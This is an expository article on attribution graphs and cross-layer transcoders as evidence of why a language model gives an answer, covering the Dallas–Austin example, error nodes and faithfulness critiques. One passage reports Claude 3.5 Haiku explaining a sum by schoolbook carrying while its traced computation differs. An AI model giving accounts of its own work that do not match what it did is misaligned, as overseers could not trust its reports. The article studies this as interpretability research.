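# Attribution graphs for single prompts as evidence of why a language model gave an answer

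## What an attribution graph is and what it is asked to show

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation behind one output of a language model on one prompt. The words of the prompt are at one end and the candidate next words are at the other. Between them are intermediate units that a person can often name, such as a unit that is active on text about Texas. Weighted arrows connect all of these. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow, draw these graphs to find out why a model gave a particular answer.

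To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a more readable substitute for part of the network, then trace the computation in that substitute. Any conclusion about the original model therefore depends on how well the substitute represents it.

### How a language model arrives at a next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produce them one at a time. Each token of the prompt starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

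x_mid = x + (the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total x is the residual stream. Every component only adds to it, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything earlier components added. We can therefore ask how much each earlier component contributed to a later one.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and uses these weights, called its attention pattern, to copy transformed information from those positions into the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately with many neurons, each applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score per candidate token, and the logits into probabilities. Given the prompt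 "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin".

Trying to follow this computation by reading the neurons one by one mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch a major impediment to understanding language models in particular.

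### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer with units that are easier to read. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and there are far more features than numbers in the stream. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when active. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the activations. The penalty drives most features to zero on any given token. Ideally, each of the few that remain active corresponds to something recognisable.

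Transcoder features are often interpretable. One feature in GPT2-small, a small, early language model, responds most strongly to tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are mainly endings of Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a blind comparison of transcoders and sparse autoencoders, the older tool, on one layer of a model with 410 million parameters. They judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not interpretable. For sparse autoencoders, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. With samples of that size, the two are about level.

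The advantage of a transcoder lies elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in the network into features, but it leaves the MLP layers between those points as they were. The effect of one feature on a later one then runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder takes the place of the MLP, so a simple product gives the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token:

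(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor changes from prompt to prompt. The second is a fixed property of the trained weights.

Ameisen and colleagues changed the design in one respect. In a per-layer transcoder a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads the stream at one layer ℓ, but it contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones:

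a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) holds the feature activations at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the MLP output at that layer. JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. CLTs use cross-layer features because similar features tend to turn up in layer after layer, each passing the same concept on to the next, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. On one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output took 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the same number of features, a CLT has more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers, or about nine in an 18-layer model.

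Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a small model built for research and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model swaps every MLP output for its reconstruction and leaves attention to run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a substitute that gives a different answer half the time is a poor tool for explaining one particular answer. The models disagree partly because errors accumulate, as a slightly wrong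 output at layer 3 becomes a slightly wrong input at layer 4.

They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before passing it to each component), and hold both fixed. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant. For example, if the true output were (3.0, −1.0) and the reconstruction were (2.7, −0.8), they would add (0.3, −0.2).

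All activations and logits of the local replacement model now equal those of the original by construction. A badly trained transcoder would achieve the same match with larger corrections, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder is well trained. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

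### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- an input node for each token of the prompt, which carries that token's embedding
- a feature node for each feature active at a given position, so that a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes
- an error node for each correction, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for where the correction came from
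- an output node for each likely next token.

Whoever builds the graph chooses how many output nodes to include. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that includes the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

Edges start at input, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

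A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of source activation. The pre-activation is the target's input before the threshold applies. To obtain w, one adds up every linear route by which the source's decoder vectors can reach the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads, each weighted by the recorded attention pattern. Written out for a cross-layer feature,

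w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e_t

with one term for each layer ℓ to which s writes before t reads. Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for that layer, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J(ℓ) is a matrix that carries a change in the stream at the source's position to the target's position and layer while everything nonlinear stays frozen. If no attention head and no rescaling intervenes, J leaves the vector unchanged, and the expression reduces to the product of decoder and encoder in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. In practice a single backward pass from the target yields all its incoming edges at once.

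A small example with invented numbers shows what the weights add up to. Four nodes feed into a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" and is active on the last token of the Dallas prompt.

| Source node | Activation a_s | Weight w(s→t) | Edge A(s→t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
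| Sum (pre-activation of "say Austin") | | | 4.0 |

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges, in this case 4.0. (Some transcoders, including those in circuit-tracer, also add a constant bias for each feature.) If the threshold is 1.0, the feature is active at 4.0 and becomes a source, with an edge to the "Austin" logit. An error node's vector already includes its size, so its activation is treated as 1.

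A feature's indirect effect along a path is its activation multiplied by each of the weights on that path. Suppose the "Texas" feature's activation of 4.0 is the sum of an edge of 3.0 from "Dallas" (2.0 × 1.5) and an edge of 1.0 from a "state" feature. "Dallas" then contributes 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8 to "say Austin" through "Texas", and 0.4 directly, so most of its effect in this toy case is indirect.

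These sums divide up an activation that has occurred, and are a less exact guide to what would happen if something changed. If "Dallas" were removed from the example, the sums imply that "say Austin" would fall by 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, to 1.8. But the removal would leave "Texas" with a pre-activation of only 1.0. If its threshold is 1.5, "Texas" would switch off, and "say Austin" would lose the full 2.4 from "Texas" as well as the 0.4, ending at 1.2. The direct effects are linear only while the same features stay active.

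A real graph is much larger. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, then group the remaining features into supernodes by hand.

### The Dallas graph

Asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas has become the standard example of the method, mainly because it tests a clear question. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training, and it would output "Austin" in both cases.

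*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital city. Both groups then promote "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features just before the output. In addition to this two-step route, a shortcut edge runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

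Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning in this example. They warn that the graph considerably simplifies the true mechanism, and they tested the graph's main steps by suppressing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues traced the prompt in that model using a CLT with 2.5 million features and again found a Texas group in the middle. A joint review from August 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode also reports the shortcut. On a reworded version of the prompt, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that some paths in Gemma-2 2B go straight from Dallas to Austin, while others pass through Texas.

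### Which models researchers have traced

The method is recent. Others had proposed transcoders before 2024 but had not explored them. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and developed a way to trace a feature on a given input back to the earlier features that caused it. Their algorithm kept only the strongest contributors at each step.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a methods paper by Ameisen and colleagues together with a collection of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which includes the Dallas graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core of their graph construction as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features. They added the CLT, error nodes, pruning based on the whole graph, and an interactive viewer.

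Outsiders had no public implementation of the full procedure until May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features. The library works on open-weight models and first supported Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 completes a sentence with a larger number than one it has just seen. By the time of the joint review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, added Qwen3 4B to the models available there. The circuit-tracer paper of November 2025 extends the list to Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

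Most of these open graphs use per-layer transcoders because CLTs take a lot of compute to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a library meant to make them easier to train. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, but note that applications of CLTs in the literature remain limited. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that add a kind of node for attention, and redrew the Dallas graph as an illustration.

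Most of these models are small, which affects which behaviours and mechanisms the graphs can describe. According to the joint review, both are often less interesting in small models than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What "reason" means in this setting

In an attribution graph, a reason is a causal step in the computation of one output, for example, "The Texas features were active and raised the score of 'Austin'." Such a reason applies only to the prompt being studied. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

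A reason of this kind differs from a justification. The facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas justify the answer, and would do so even if the model had memorised the whole sentence and used no Texas feature. A causal step can also contribute to an output without justifying it. Goodfire's researchers traced GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any sensible continuation is a number above 11. One of the features they found promotes even numbers after odd ones. Whether a number is even has no bearing on whether it is larger than 11, but if the feature helped produce the output, it is still one of the reasons for it.

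The reason a model gave an answer is also distinct from the model's own account of what it did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, received 95, and asked how it had got there. The model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. The graph traced back from "95" does not show that procedure. One set of features estimates the sum at about 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results combine into 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process, so the two need not match. The reply may well be a good justification for the answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model computed it. The graph could also be mistaken, and it needs checking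 before anyone uses it to overrule the model's account.

### Three questions to ask of any graph

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate graphs under three headings.

Interpretability concerns whether a person can understand the features, the groups and the graph as a whole. The researchers use some numerical measures, such as the average path length, but rely heavily on subjective judgement. They leave readers to decide whether a grouping into supernodes makes sense.

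A graph is sufficient if the parts it shows are enough to account for the output. The strict test is to run the replacement model without corrections and see whether it gives the same answer, but a single error along the way can change that answer. Milder tests measure how much of the influence on the output passes through features and input tokens rather than error nodes. Neither kind of test applies to the simplest diagrams in the methods paper, which deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a mathematics problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the remaining parts are sufficient.

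An attribution graph is mechanistically faithful if the original model uses the steps in the graph. Researchers test this by changing a feature's activation inside the original model and checking whether the effects match those the graph predicts. The steps don't have to be necessary for the answer. If the route through Texas and the shortcut were each sufficient to produce "Austin", neither would be necessary, but both would still be part of how the model arrived at it.

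A graph can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The Dallas graph could have clear labels and little influence from error nodes even if Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" some other way. A graph could also show only real steps while most of the computation sits in error nodes that nobody can read.

Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses. They write that because the graphs come from a replacement model, they can't support conclusions about the underlying model with certainty, and experiments on that model must confirm them. They also found the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. "The answer went through Texas" therefore describes the local replacement model, where anyone can verify it by adding up the edges, but it remains a conjecture about Claude 3.5 Haiku until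 experiments on that model confirm it.

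## How a replacement model can match the output by a different mechanism

The corrections restore every true MLP output, so the local replacement model would match the original on its prompt no matter what the transcoder had learned. Even if the transcoder's features never activated, the outputs would still match, and the graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach "Austin" in the same way.

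Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is slightly too generous. Suppose the original computes x² and the transcoder has learned 2x. At x = 3 the original gives 9 and the transcoder 6, so the correction is 3 and the local model is 2x + 3, which also gives 9. At x = 4 the original gives 16 and the local model 11. A first-order Taylor approximation, 6x − 9, would give 15, because it matches the original's slope at x = 3 as well as its value. The local replacement model matches only the value and takes its slopes from the transcoder. The edges of an attribution graph depend on those slopes, so the match in output that the correction guarantees doesn't show that the edges are right.

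### The match without corrections

The uncorrected replacement model is a real test because nothing forces its output to match the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues measured its 50% match on prompts drawn at random from an open dataset of pretraining text, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies as the Pile. They kept only prompts with correct predictions made with less than 80% confidence.

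The confidence limit removes "boring" tokens, which are nearly certain and which even a mediocre substitute would get right. The other condition excludes cases where the original model was wrong, so the replacement model matches it only when the replacement is also correct. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 Small and describes this as consistent with the earlier result.

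Even high agreement on outputs doesn't show that a replacement model uses the original model's mechanism, because a transcoder can produce the right token through the wrong features. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts chosen for the behaviour under study. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition isn't the reason no "extractive circuits" turned up in that network, but agreement on outputs can't rule that out.

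*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues in general terms that if faithfulness means matching outputs, two mechanisms that always gave the same output in tests would count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one corresponded to nothing in the other. The paper is a little unfair to the method when it presents this as the accepted standard of faithfulness, since Ameisen and colleagues define faithfulness by how the models respond to perturbations. But it is a sound objection to relying on the 50% figure, and it would apply equally to 100%.

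A replacement model can also match the original model's outputs more closely without producing a better graph. In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe fine-tuning transcoders end to end on GPT-2. This brought the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence runs through features and tokens.

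### Features that the original does not have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case small enough to check by hand, in a note he describes as very preliminary. The original computes the absolute value of each number in a list, which takes two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When he trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder acquired a further feature, which responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

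contribution = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are learned constants. The original has no such unit and processes p like any other input, whereas the transcoder has memorised it.

The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because one memorised feature can handle p, whereas the general features need three active at once. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

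The two mechanisms give different outputs when the input changes. With the illustrative values λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature receives 3 − 2 = 1 on p and outputs 1 in each of the first three places, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) in those places, while the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph drawn for p would show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs, although each output in the original depends on only one.

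The Jacobian is the table of all such slopes, from every input to every output. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, and the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features were slightly rotated. He presents this as a sign that the problem is tractable, not as the ideal solution.

### Chains that a cross-layer transcoder shortens

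Olah's example involves a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can diverge from the original model's mechanism in another way, because their features write directly to later layers. This also shortens the paths in CLT graphs, which makes the graphs easier to read.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length 7 in which Copenhagen features activate one another in sequence. The CLT collapses these into features at layer 1. If the model is only repeating the same information, little is lost. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other in turn. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also takes place in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

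Training can reward this kind of collapse even where the steps are different. The sparsity penalty in their CLT is a sum, over features, of terms of the form

λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

where a_i is the activation of feature i and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a joined length of 1, and a feature that writes to nine layers has a joined length of √9 = 3. Nine separate features would pay for nine lengths of 1. The tanh flattens out for large values, which makes the single feature cheaper still. One early feature with many decoders therefore costs much less than a series of features, whether the later layers repeat a concept or compute something new from it.

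In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network whose mechanism they had set by hand. It receives four inputs a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer checks each pair. One of its neurons, for example, computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a = +1 and b = −1 and otherwise 0. A single neuron in the second layer combines the results and activates only if the two inputs differ in both pairs.

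A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features recognised the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and four others each detected that a pair was equal. Together they worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph drawn from this CLT would show one step where the network takes two. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, kept the second step. Erasing the first layer's results before the second layer reads them would expose the difference, because the original network could no longer give the answer, while the CLT's first-layer features would already have written it.

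Evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In GPT-2, Lange and colleagues' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matched setup had roughly equal numbers across layers. They also compared graphs of Gemma-2 2B reciting the MIT software licence, at the point where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes words related to selling and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists, and together they produce "sell". With a CLT, the relevant features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which encode the identity of a token. A reader would conclude from the CLT graph that the model had memorised the passage outright, but from the per-layer graph that it relied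 heavily on general grammar.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. They also note that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be infeasible for ordinary text. Still, their result makes shortcut edges hard to interpret. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" may reflect a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the CLT may have left out a step that the model computes.

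If per-layer transcoders miss one feature in a long chain, the trace breaks off there. Ameisen and colleagues count protection against such breaks among the advantages of CLTs. In the joint review's tests on GPT-2, CLTs also generally achieved better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. But the replacement score rises when more of a graph's influence runs through features, and it doesn't fall when a feature skips a step.

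### Number tasks with an independent account

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out part of the mechanism by other means, so we can compare attribution graphs with their accounts. The best-known case is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) present evidence that language models represent numbers on something like a helix and add them using trigonometry. In their account, one component represents the number's size and others repeat with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure.

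For example, a model can use two coordinates to place the ten digits on a circle, with 3 between 2 and 4. Ten features, one for each digit, can also identify the digit, with only one active at a time. Training the replacement model favours the ten features because it rewards sparsity as well as accurate reconstruction. But the list of active features doesn't show that 3 is next to 4, so a reader can't use it to identify a computation that rotates around the circle.

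Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict. They describe the CLT features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. Some important features, such as those for sums beginning with 95, have no periodic description. They consider this consistent with some error in the helix account. They concede that the CLT may not divide the computation in the simplest way, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be artefacts.

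According to Olah's note, a transcoder that approximates a curve with many separate features may still respond as the original does, in which case its account is cumbersome but not false. The shape of the features doesn't show whether the account of addition is merely cumbersome or false.

There is some evidence that the features correspond to real parts of a model. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, organised by period. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found features in three open transcoders that closely match these neurons. Removing the contributions of those features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. They also found a weaker group of features that resemble the neurons less closely, and they consider this group an artefact of training.

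The other comparison uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had found neurons in GPT-2 that jointly suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. Goodfire's researchers drew a CLT graph for the prompt and measured, for about a hundred starting years, how strongly its most influential features promote each possible end year.

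Many of the features favour larger numbers, which broadly agrees with the earlier work. But the feature with the strongest effect on "18" favours end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year is 90. One feature has an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11. The feature ranked 14th of 137 promotes small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires. Goodfire's researchers say the narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons did.

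Some of this contrast may come from the CLT dividing a broad mechanism into narrow pieces, which is likely, according to the joint review, given the incentive towards sparsity. Some may also come from differences in method. Goodfire selected features on one prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined statistics from many, which could have filtered out distracting units. The measure of promotion was also developed for neurons, which each write one vector, whereas a CLT feature writes several. The replication shows that a CLT can find relevant structure without a hand-designed search, but not whether GPT-2 itself contains anything as narrow as a feature for the year 11.

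### One model, several dictionaries

The size of a transcoder's dictionary, the set of features it learns, matters as well as the dictionary's type. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Features also tended to become more specific as the CLT grew. A graph from a small dictionary might therefore have one node for a concept that a larger dictionary splits among several features, with different ones active on different prompts.

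Two transcoders of the same type and size can differ as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of per-layer transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run contained a close match for both its encoder and its decoder.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between seeds | Shared and matching a single neuron | Shared features' part of all activations |
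|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

About 30% of the features in the smallest dictionary recur, compared with about 2% in the largest. For most of the dictionary sizes Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, more than half of the recurring features closely match a single neuron of the original model. They call these matching features "neuron features".

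They also compared Jacobians, which tested the slopes that the corrections leave unchecked. On a scale where 1 means two Jacobians point in the same direction, the transcoder scored about 0.3 against the original MLP. Neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. By this measure, most of the dictionary contributes little to how the layer responds to small changes.

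Olah would not expect a perfect score even from a good transcoder. When a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the Jacobian contains small effects that belong to those other concepts, and a transcoder need not copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested faithfulness only to first order. They acknowledge that a substantial number of features in JumpReLU transcoders recur without matching a neuron. Some features that match no neuron are easy to interpret. In their tests with 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the selected neuron almost never did. They remain unsure how far the original model represents such features.

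*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) suggests that whole graphs change less with the training seed than individual features do. Li trained sparse autoencoders from several seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and used the graph from one seed to reconstruct the graph from another. When each feature could pair with at most one feature from the other seed, the reconstruction captured 0.22 of the whole graph, measured in squared edge weights. When a feature could correspond to a weighted combination of several, this rose to 0.57. For the part of the graph that involves active features, it reached 0.85.

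An attribution graph normally keeps only the features that are active on the prompt. When Li applied that rule to the second seed's graph, the 0.85 fell to 0.47. Most of the loss came from features just below the activation cutoff, and restoring the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 0.73 of the loss. The two seeds' graphs therefore match fairly well in the effects between layers, but much less in which features count as active. Li used sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, on a very small model, so the figures may not carry over to transcoders. They suggest that a claim about one numbered feature depends more on the seed than a claim about a broad direction of influence.

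### How far matching each layer narrows the possibilities

The transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer over a broad range of text, which gives defenders of the method a good reply to the charge that it only imitates the model's final output. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. A substitute that has to match the original at every layer has much less room to diverge from it than one that only has to output "Austin" at the end.

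This argument is strongest for per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reconstruct the output of layer 10 partly from features it read at layer 1, so it doesn't have to follow the model's steps in between, as in the network with two pairs of inputs. Even within one layer, a transcoder can reconstruct the output accurately on the training data while computing a different function. Ameisen and colleagues say that even zero error on that data would not guarantee the same mechanism.

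Nor does agreement on every possible input determine a unique set of parts. The absolute value has at least two exact forms:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

|x| = 2 · ReLU(x) − x

The second form is what a transcoder could learn if it had an additional linear connection from input to output, a design that the joint review also tested. At x = 2, the output of 2 comes from a single feature in the first form, but in the second it is the sum of 4 from a feature and −2 from the linear connection. The two forms are the same function, so no choice of x can distinguish them. Evidence for one over the other would have to come from the internal parts of the original, such as a neuron for negative inputs.

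Defenders can also cite the joint review, in which Lindsey and colleagues report that the groups that reimplemented the method reproduced many of the original findings. Reproduction guards against mistakes in one laboratory's code or training, but groups that use the same sparsity penalty could also reproduce its biases.

In the MIT licence example, only an intervention on the original model gave a reason to prefer the per-layer graph to the CLT graph. The per-layer graph contained present-tense-verb features that had no counterpart in the CLT graph. When Lange and colleagues steered Gemma-2 2B against those features, its prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, which the model could not have memorised.

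## Error nodes and the computation they leave unexplained

Even a good transcoder leaves part of each MLP output unexplained, and in an attribution graph this remainder appears as error nodes.

### Where an error node comes from

Every combination of layer and position has its own error node. The 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has no MLP in its first layer, so its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers 17 layers. A ten-token prompt therefore gives 170 error nodes. Each node holds a whole vector containing everything the transcoder missed at that layer and position, whether that was one concept, several, or noise.

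An error node's outgoing edges work much like those of a feature:

A(r→t) = r · J · e_t

Here r is the error vector, and J and e_t are the same as in the formula for features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same step as multiplying the error vector by the gradient of the target. In the earlier example, the error is (0.3, −0.2). If no attention head or rescaling intervenes, its edge to a later feature with the encoder vector (2, 1) is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and its edge to one with the encoder vector (1, 2) is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The same error therefore raises the first feature and lowers the second.

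The graph doesn't show what produced the error. In the original model, the error is r = MLP(x) − T(x), where x is the residual stream and T(x) is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output, so r depends on every earlier component that contributed to x. (In a CLT, the reconstruction also depends directly on features from earlier layers.) But the local replacement model fixes r at its value on this prompt. Changing an earlier component therefore doesn't change r, so any edge into the error node would have a weight of zero.

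Tracing the error further back in the original model would require going through all the neurons of the layer, the problem that led researchers to use transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Following the edges back from "Austin" therefore leads either to a token of the prompt or to an error node, where the explanation stops before reaching the prompt.

Gaps also appear in a graph when nobody has computed the edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. When Ameisen and colleagues build a graph step by step for a long prompt, they count the features they haven't yet explored as errors. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to a model that generates images and put untraced features into separate "truncation-error" nodes.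 The separation is useful because more computing time would reduce the truncation error, whereas reducing the reconstruction error requires a better transcoder.

### How large the errors are

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%, even though its CLT had three times as many features. The published case studies on Haiku therefore use the less accurate CLT.

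Normalising usually means dividing the squared error by the variance of the true outputs, so 0% is a perfect reconstruction and 100% no better than always predicting the average output. If these figures follow that convention, they compare squared lengths, and the error is larger than the percentages suggest. The square root of 0.217 is 0.47, so the error vector at a typical point in Haiku would be nearly half as long as the part of the output that varies. For the 18-layer model it would be about a third as long.

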